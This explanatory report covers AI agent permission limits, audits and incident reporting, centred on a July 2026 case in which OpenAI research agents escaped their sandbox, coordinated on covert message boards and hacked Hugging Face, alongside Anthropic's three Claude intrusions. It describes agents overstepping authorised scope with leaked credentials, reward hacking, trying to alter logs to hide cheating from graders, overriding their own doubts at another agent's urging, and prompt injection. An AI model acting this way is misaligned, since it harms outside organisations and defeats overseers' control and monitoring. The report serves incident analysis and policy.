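# Permission limits, behavioural audits and incident reports for AI agents: what regulators propose after agents exceeded their authorised scope

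## What agents, permissions, audits and incident reports are

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can take actions over many steps as well as produce text. Agents arrange meetings, write and run software, and move data between company systems, often with nobody watching each step. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July 2026 several of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Since then, regulators and legislators have mainly demanded that companies limit what an agent may do, examine how it behaves over time, and report incidents quickly. Most of the terms for these measures come from computer security and accident investigation.

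### How an agent acts

Definitions of an agent differ in detail. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives the model tools. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) found no consensus on a definition in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but it wrote that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

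The model only produces output, usually text. Suppose an office worker has an agent that may read her calendar and draft emails but may not send them, and she asks it to arrange lunch with a supplier next week. The scaffolding passes the model her request and a list of tools for listing calendar events, searching emails and creating drafts. The list has no tool for sending, so nothing the model outputs can send an email. The model first outputs a request, in a fixed format, for next week's events. The scaffolding carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model as more text. The model might then output a request to search for the supplier's last email, and after that a request to create a draft invitation. Then the loop stops, and the worker reads the draft and sends it herself.

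Google already offers connectors that let agents search a user's email, list calendar events and create drafts. To use such a service, an agent needs a credential, which is a secret key or token that works much like a password. Google's connectors give the agent the same permissions as its user, and Anthropic likewise says its model Claude "mirrors your existing permissions". This stops an agent from opening files that its user could not open, but it otherwise limits the agent little, because most people's accounts can do far more than any single task needs.

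### Authorised scope, and three ways of leaving it

An agent's authorised scope is the set of actions, systems and data that the people responsible for it have allowed it to use for a task. This can differ a good deal from what the software permits. Six cyber security agencies from five countries give two examples of the gap in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026): a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox. If the calendar bot reads the chief executive's diary to answer a junior colleague's question, it has probably exceeded its scope, even though the software allowed the access.

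Agents can exceed their authorised scope because an attacker hijacks them, because their instructions were vague, or because they pursue a task by means nobody allowed. These causes require different remedies.

Attackers usually hijack an agent by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read. The model receives the user's request and the contents of her inbox as one body of text, so an email that says to forward the latest invoice can work as a command. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes such an exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which testers planted instructions by email and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when someone gets it to do something that it has permission to do and they do not.

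Even without an attacker, a vague instruction can lead an agent to do something the user didn't intend. "Clear my Friday" could mean declining the day's meetings or deleting them from everyone's calendar. Ezell and colleagues also cite an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. In such cases, whether the request or the agent was at fault depends on exactly what the user typed, which is one reason investigators want to see the prompts.

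In the hardest cases, the task is clear and nobody interferes, but the agent still uses forbidden means. A mild form is called specification gaming, in which the agent meets the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. The cyber agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. The July incident also belongs here, since OpenAI's agents had hacking exercises to solve and looked for the answers on other companies' computers. NIST lists the behaviour of "uncompromised models" as a separate risk from attacks and deliberately planted backdoors. Filtering out hostile emails does not reduce this risk, and clearer instructions help only as far as the model follows them.

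### Limits enforced from outside the model

A permission boundary is a technical or legal limit on what an agent can reach or do, enforced by something other than the model. Withholding the tool for sending email is one example. Instructing the agent not to send email does not create a boundary, because the model may fail to follow the instruction and an attacker may override it. IMDA therefore advises organisations to block a tool through access controls rather than rely on a prompt telling the agent not to use it.

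The standard principle for setting permissions in computer security is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. For the lunch invitation, that might mean reading one calendar and the supplier's emails for a few minutes, and creating one draft. Organisations often grant much more because it is easier. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor connected tool then inherits the agent's access and can approve payments. Checking permissions at each action would reduce that risk, and the agencies also want developers to prevent agents from changing their own privileges.

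An agent's permissions can also change. Claude's Gmail connector could not send email until Anthropic added that ability in August 2026, 9to5Google reported. Approval before sending is the default, according to TechRadar, and administrators on Team and Enterprise plans decide whether members may turn it off. A change of settings can therefore remove the human check that replaced the hard limit. Even where human approval is required, IMDA warns of alert fatigue among people who must approve a constant stream of actions, and of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably before.

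A sandbox is a boundary around a whole working environment. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which limit the code a model can run and can keep its actions from affecting anything outside. Developers use them to test abilities such as hacking without putting others at risk. A completely sealed sandbox is awkward to work in because software constantly needs to fetch other software. OpenAI therefore allowed a connection to an internal package service, which its agents used to reach the internet.

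An agent can cause harm even within well-designed permission limits. For example, an assistant that is allowed to draft emails can draft one containing false information, and no access rule will prevent this.

### Tests before release and behavioural audits

Before release, a developer can test an agent on chosen tasks in a controlled setting. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that such tests suit failures someone has anticipated, while real use brings unexpected tasks, new attacks and behaviour that appears only in deployment. Agents are also harder to test because they may behave differently under evaluation, as the cyber agencies warn, and because identical prompts can lead to different actions from one run to the next. A good result is evidence about one version of an agent on one set of tasks, and that evidence weakens as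 the tools, the model or the surroundings change.

In a behavioural audit, an auditor examines what an agent did over a past period, such as the last month, using the agent's logs and recorded reasoning. For the email assistant, the auditor would list every calendar it opened, every draft it created and every request that a boundary blocked, then compare the list with the authorised scope. Live monitoring uses some of the same data to raise an alarm or stop the agent in the middle of a task. An auditor has more time, and can find a pattern in actions that each looked harmless.

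The recorded reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, is working text that many models produce before they act. It can reveal a lot. Ezell and colleagues mention an evaluation of an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought showed a plan to cheat by skipping software tests. They also cite a finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) that penalising a model for such reasoning can lead it to hide the bad behaviour. Auditors therefore also need the record of actions, because they may miss a good deal if they read only the reasoning.

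Collecting that record is hard. Agents produce enormous logs with much repetition, and their tools may do things that the monitoring system never captures. Agents can also damage the evidence. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies therefore advise running agents where they have no write access to logs.

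Companies also cannot rely on software alone to detect incidents. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, studied incidents in generative AI cloud services and found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them.

### What an incident report is for

An incident report is an account of a failure that a company gives to an outside party, usually a public authority. Reports are meant to warn others, since a malicious email that can hijack one firm's assistant can probably hijack the same product elsewhere. They are also meant to let authorities act in time to help, for instance by contacting victims or opening an investigation. A third purpose is to learn from failures. The model for this is aviation, where investigators collect reports of accidents and near misses and sort the causes by level, from the pilot's error up to the airline's organisation.

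These purposes conflict. A warning has to go out fast, on few facts, whereas learning requires the prompts, the tool records and the chain of thought, which take time to assemble and which companies regard as sensitive. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents usually lack such material because they rely on voluntary and published information. The European Commission's approach is to take reports in stages, with a brief account first and the root cause in the final version. Sidhu and colleagues still find no agreement on whether a report should support a full causal analysis or only flag an event that warrants one.

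A reporting threshold and a reporting clock determine when a company must report an incident. The threshold is the test an event must meet. Some laws require actual harm, while others also cover certain events that only raise the risk of harm. The clock is the time allowed between a starting event and the report, which ranges from 24 hours to 15 days in current AI laws. If the clock starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, the start date can be disputed. For example, an agent might exceed its scope in May and trigger an alarm in June, but the company's engineers might not understand what happened until July.

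A near miss is an event that could have caused reportable harm but did not. For example, a hijacked assistant might try to forward an invoice but have no tool to send it. The attack on the agent worked, but nothing left the company. The OECD calls an event an "incident" if it leads to harm and a "hazard" if it plausibly could. Other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

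People disagree about whether the law should require such reports. Dixon and Frase (2025), whose proposal Sidhu and colleagues discuss, favour compulsory reporting of all incidents and near misses. The argument for this is that small events can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt, but reporting them all would burden companies and the officials who must read the reports. That burden could be heavy with agents, because a boundary may block many requests a day and most blocked requests will be simple mistakes. A workable rule would have to pick out the few that suggest a hijacking or a deliberate attempt to get around a limit.

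Who must report an incident depends on which company is the developer and which is the deployer. The developer builds the model, and the deployer puts an agent built on it to use. For example, Anthropic develops Claude, and a law firm that connects Claude to its staff's inboxes is a deployer. One company can be both, as OpenAI was when it ran its own agents in its own tests. IMDA also places other firms between the two, such as suppliers of platforms and tools. Developers and deployers have different evidence about an incident. The law firm knows what its assistant was supposed to do and which permissions it had, while Anthropic knows how it trained the model and may see the same fault at other customers. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see every sign of an incident.

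### How the measures depend on each other

Permission limits prevent agents from exceeding their scope, audits detect the cases in which the limits fail, and incident reports pass the findings to people outside the company. Each step depends on the one before. An auditor cannot establish that an agent exceeded its scope if nobody wrote the scope down, and blocked requests are among the most useful entries in the log. A report can contain only what somebody recorded and noticed. If the reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that never looks for incidents may never have to report one, so a reporting duty without a duty to monitor gives companies a reason not to look. Reports can also improve the limits, since other companies can fix the weakness that one company's agent found.

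Incident reporting can fail inside a single company. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not recognise the significance of these findings, and the tests resumed.

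## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Agents at OpenAI had been getting around their restrictions for about two months before OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published this history in a technical report on 26 August 2026, after an investigation with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

### Warnings from May to early July

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It intended most of the agents in these runs to work alone, many of them without internet access, but they shared the internal package service. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave one agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent kept working and tried, without success, to reach the internet through the package service. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database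 file, left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and started writing their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write to the service, so they did not have to hack anything to create the board.

By 26 May agents had also found a way onto the internet through the service, partly by using information from the message board. The internal team noticed the messages and the disallowed access at about that time. Agents had also been using leaked Hugging Face user tokens. On 13 May an agent whose run allowed some internet access used one to look for a file, and on 26 May others used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity is connected to the July intrusion more than six weeks later, although both involved Hugging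 Face and the same kind of credential.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks, gained administrator rights over the package service. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a specified weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way further into the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity continued for another week, until it disabled the service late on 4 July.

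On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day OpenAI reported the weakness to JFrog, which develops the software. Rebuilding the service incidentally wiped the message board. The leaders in charge were still unaware of the board, although responders had seen it on 27 June. The tests resumed on 7 July.

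According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its shorter summary, published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could". For 27 June at least, "should" seems right, because by then the responders understood a good deal of what the agents were doing.

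### The intrusion

Agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. The best figures for its size come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, conducted at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them went on to join the attack on Hugging Face.

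The agents ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold, but with its safeguards reduced. The other, which drove most of the attack, was an internal research model that a small number of staff used. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things.

Many of the agents were stuck on their exercises and began to look for help elsewhere. On 9 July one took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. The application hosted a related hacking test, and the agent searched it for solutions but found nothing useful. Agents later used the application to reach Hugging Face. Modal has confirmed that its own platform remained secure. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board for the other agents.

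Agents then combined these credentials with previously unknown weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. Early on 11 July they obtained secrets from one of its production servers, and that afternoon they ran their own commands there for the first time. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. On 12 July they collected credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's messaging platform, and on 13 July they copied source code. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a code change, but nobody merged the change and it never reached the live product.

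In total, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle datasets which users upload. They gained full control of at least one machine. They also downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account and four private code repositories, and copied rows from private datasets into public Hugging Face repositories.

OpenAI (2026) reported in a 28 July update to its first public statement that agents had also used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and stage files and another for storage, and only read data in the remaining two. OpenAI added that agents had entered "a few" more accounts during other evaluations, but did not name the services.

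### Two investigations meet

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but the company did not know which model was behind it. It had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering in the public models and datasets. It had not yet established whether the attack affected customers' data. It had closed the weaknesses, replaced the credentials it knew the attacker had reached, and informed law enforcement.

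Hugging Face's investigators wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first had safeguards that the attacking agents lacked, and these blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The investigators instead used an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own machines.

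OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around credentials for the package service. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Some ran on a different internal model and had picked up keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind. In the hours after the alert, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

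On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. During its investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible for the breach, and said so publicly on 21 July.

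That first statement credits OpenAI's security team with discovering the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate but incomplete. The alert concerned OpenAI's own network and came three days after the victim published its disclosure and six days after the intrusion ended. Without the matching credentials, the two companies might have kept investigating separately for some time.

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI mentioned a "pre-release model". A week later, the company said this was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted this short update with the detailed technical account Hugging Face had released by then. OpenAI published its full report four weeks after that.

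By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that all work with the family of research models had stopped. The company ended all training and use of the model at issue on 25 July, but on 29 July it found another version from the same family still running.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI names four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

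The first comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful results and becomes more likely to repeat whatever produced them. If cheating produces the result, training reinforces cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI found an example in the training of the models involved. An agent was asked to recreate a software library it could not see, and it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. In another case, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a certain time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time there and was rewarded. OpenAI later reviewed the recorded reasoning from one training run that contributed to the research model and found that this sort of probing had become more frequent as the run went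 on.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, some of which may have no solution, but the agents rarely gave up. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to find the board and take part, and for this test OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do.

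OpenAI had trained its agents to communicate through an official tool when working together on a shared task. The company believes the models generalised from this training. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool left notes in shared systems, often just as a memory aid, and other agents found the notes and replied. Over one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

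The attack also gained the agents nothing on the test. Most had already obtained the correct flag by a shortcut before they attacked Hugging Face. They had read the published description of ExploitGym, which mentions a second check on whether the agent found the flag by exploiting the intended weakness, and they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI's first statement described the attack as a search for solutions. OpenAI's August summary includes both explanations but still lists looking up answers as a primary driver.

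### Doubts about scope

The recorded reasoning shows that some agents recognised the limits of their task. One noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized". It then added "Yet goal solution" and continued.

In another case, a goal spread from one agent to another. An agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems when it wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" on the illicit message board with a deadline of six minutes. The first agent treated this as permission ("GO authorization arrived!") and continued, although the second agent had no power to widen its authorised scope.

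Other agents declined. One read the board, described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical" and left. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected. A few agents took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. These examples make it hard to argue that the models could not tell where the exercise ended. However, OpenAI picked them from a very large body of transcripts and did not report in its summary how many agents declined.

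OpenAI also found that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide the cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use, and it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The models wrote openly about the tampering attempts in their reasoning, which made the attempts fairly easy to find afterwards.

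### Safeguards missing from the test

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without several protections that its customers' agents have. It had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. The agents also lacked the production system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds. They did not have auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. OpenAI's monitors of recorded reasoning covered most internal coding agents and many large training runs, but not these evaluations.

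OpenAI says it left out the classifiers because it wanted to measure the most a model could do, and testing a model that refuses to hack reveals little about its hacking ability. That is a fair reason for removing refusals inside a sealed environment, but it does not explain the missing monitors, because watching an agent's reasoning does not make the agent worse at the test. OpenAI says the monitors were missing because it had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding rather than on research workloads.

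After the incident, OpenAI tested some of the protections. The instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

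These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI and from tests made in hindsight. The company had improved its monitors' ability to recognise exactly the behaviour seen in this incident, so the last estimate is probably better than it would be for a new incident. The usefulness of an alert also depends on the response to it, as with the alert on 27 June, which people had investigated.

### What OpenAI changed

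OpenAI's plan covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response. By the end of August, OpenAI had put some of it into effect and was still developing other parts.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by models to run in isolated virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls. It is narrowing the list of outside destinations that research systems can reach, and it bars high-risk work from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, apart from a store of saved web content for specific needs. The aim is to keep models contained even if one control fails. OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to attack these defences regularly and find gaps.

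OpenAI requires monitoring of the recorded reasoning of every model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol during reinforcement learning and tests with tools. For its next generation, Astra, the rule extends to all use with tools. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default in June, when the run continued because nobody had decided to stop it. A system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page was still in development.

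OpenAI's changes to training are meant to address the causes. The company is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward an agent for recognising a broken task and stopping. It is also training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to keep to their original permissions when they come across leaked credentials or persuasive agents. It is harder to judge whether this training will work than to check that a firewall is in place, because a model that behaves well in training may still meet a situation that OpenAI did not foresee, as happened with the message board.

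To address the confusion of June and July, OpenAI is writing incident-response rules that specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an OpenAI speaker at a conference in early August described "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August.

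### Other cases involving OpenAI

OpenAI described a separate case on 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had paused a pre-release model that left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Outside researchers uncovered two larger cases. The first involved DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. In late August, a group including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Reuters reported that they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on the wiki. The agents were not supposed to write to the public internet. According to tbreak's (2026) summary of the researchers' findings, agents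 first tried to edit a cluster of German wikis on 11 May, a day before the first note on OpenAI's package service, and succeeded on 24 May. Activity rose sharply in June.

The agents used the wiki much as others used the internal message board. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, a news report on the findings, reported 3,700 distinct self-given names over six weeks. The agents posted test answers and ways around the sandbox, along with ideas for attacking the wiki and impersonating its moderators. OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident, and that the company had disclosed relevant incidents. However, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had kept quiet about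 it for weeks. Volunteers soon found other sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

The second case was an attack in May on RubyGems, the public registry where programmers share Ruby code packages. On 12 May a member of its security team announced a major attack involving hundreds of packages, and the registry suspended new sign-ups. At the time nobody publicly connected the attack with AI agents. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026) quoted Marty Haught, a board member of Ruby Central, who called it a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign". The registry had stopped the attack by 13 May.

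In September three of the wiki researchers argued that OpenAI agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, reviewed their evidence. Many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and the code looked like a language model's work. Willison found it most convincing that the agents had fetched files similar to those on the wiki, using similar tricks. Many of the packages seem to have been a roundabout way to collect public documents from UK government websites, probably for a research task. Some also tried to steal credentials known as API keys, but it is unclear whether they succeeded.

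*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers put the total at 2,000 packages and that OpenAI replied that the tasks were benign. They may well have been, since collecting public documents is harmless, and nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face in July either. In both cases, the problem was how the agents carried out their tasks. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still investigating in mid-September, so the attribution rests on strong but circumstantial evidence. Willison points out that if the attribution is correct, either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs four months later, or it knew and did not tell RubyGems.

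OpenAI's technical report also mentions a "RubyGem" among the events of 13 July. This was a single package that agents used against OpenAI's own package service, and it was unrelated to the flood of packages in May.

### Anthropic's three intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations over six runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the details.

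In each case, Claude had to find a hidden flag by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Claude was told that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied it. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude therefore did not have to break out of the test environment to reach the internet.

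The first model, Opus 4.7, could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It broke in during four separate runs, and it obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually concluded in its reasoning that the system was real, and it continued regardless. The second, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to get further in. Early in the run it had written in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it later concluded that it was in a simulation. The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on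 its own when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic regards these events as more an operational failure than an alignment failure, since it had given Claude false information about its environment. That explanation fits the second and third cases reasonably well, but it fits the first less well because Opus 4.7 continued the attack after recognising that the company was real, although in two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern in the newest model's decision to stop, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

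Anthropic publicly disclosed the intrusions at the three organisations on 30 July, three days after it had started notifying them. It had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly listed which systems were in scope. That may be right, but OpenAI's agents continued after noting that their target was out of scope, and such a list would still have left the internet connection open.

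## Permission limits in Singapore's agent framework and US standards work

Anthropic's suggested remedy, a clear list of the systems in scope, restrains an agent reliably only if something outside the model enforces the list. Two public bodies have tried to work out how to enforce such limits, though neither can fine a company for ignoring its advice. Singapore's IMDA has published a full framework for companies that deploy agents. In the US, NIST has started a project on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions, but most of that work still consists of drafts and questions.

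### Singapore's framework

According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026 as guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A company that ignores the framework may therefore still be liable if its agent deletes a customer's records.

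IMDA wants companies to decide first whether a task suits an agent. It separates an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it chooses its own steps. An agent that can only read one folder can do little damage even if it plans freely, while a strictly scripted agent can do a great deal if its script includes deleting databases. IMDA also wants companies to consider whether the agent handles sensitive data, whether it is exposed to untrusted outside material, and whether anyone can undo its actions.

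In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and changes to permissions.

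Once a company has chosen a task, IMDA asks it to apply least privilege, giving the agent only the permissions the task requires. If the agent must follow fixed steps, the company should build their order into the software rather than rely on the prompt. Permissions should expire with the session or after a set time, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. Nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

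IMDA concedes that most current systems grant fixed permissions to single individuals, which works poorly when an agent serves several people with different permissions or creates sub-agents and hands work to them.

To keep people accountable, IMDA wants a person to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, and unusual ones, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Within a company, it expects senior leaders to decide what agents may be used for and which data they may reach, product teams to build and monitor them, security teams to set baseline protections, and users to follow the rules and report faults. When an outside firm supplies the agent, the contract should settle who is responsible for security and data. If the supplier cannot offer narrowly scoped keys or a log of the agent's actions, IMDA suggests keeping sensitive data away from the agent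 or finding another product. The drug company MSD goes further and by default restricts agents that come with purchased software to that software.

### NIST's unfinished work

The main US project is at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed the project, which would examine how companies can tell agents from people, control what agents may do, link each agent to the person it acts for, and log its actions.

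Their draft consists largely of questions. The hardest is probably how to apply least privilege to an agent when "its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". A conventional payroll program makes the same requests every month, so an administrator can list them in advance. An agent settling a supplier's complaint might need the contract, the delivery record or last year's emails, and nobody knows which until it starts. The company can grant access to everything the agent might need, which abandons least privilege, or grant access piece by piece as the work proceeds, which requires a person or a system to judge each request.

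Booth and colleagues plan to adapt existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE. OAuth lets an application obtain limited access to a service without learning the user's password. SPIFFE gives running programs identities that other programs can check cryptographically. The first phase covers agents inside a company but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not address intrusions like the one at Hugging Face.

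Comments closed on 2 April, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE has since released a summary of them, but in November 2026 its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI". The project will eventually produce a voluntary practice guide for companies.

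NIST is also working on "control overlays" for AI. Its publication SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls with supplementary guidance. NIST announced the plan on 14 August 2025 (NIST, 2025) and has proposed separate overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents. In May 2026 the only publication listed under NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* was a general taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. US federal agencies have to choose their security controls from SP 800-53, so a finished overlay could strongly influence how they secure AI systems, though it would only be advice for private companies.

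NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separately requested information on agent security to inform later guidelines. This request imposes no duties either.

### The cyber agencies' stricter advice

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, announced joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. The guidance recommends much the same mechanisms in more technical detail, but differs on when to use agents. The agencies want organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest that organisations consider whether they could drop a repetitive process instead of automating it. Until standards and tests mature, the agencies would prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

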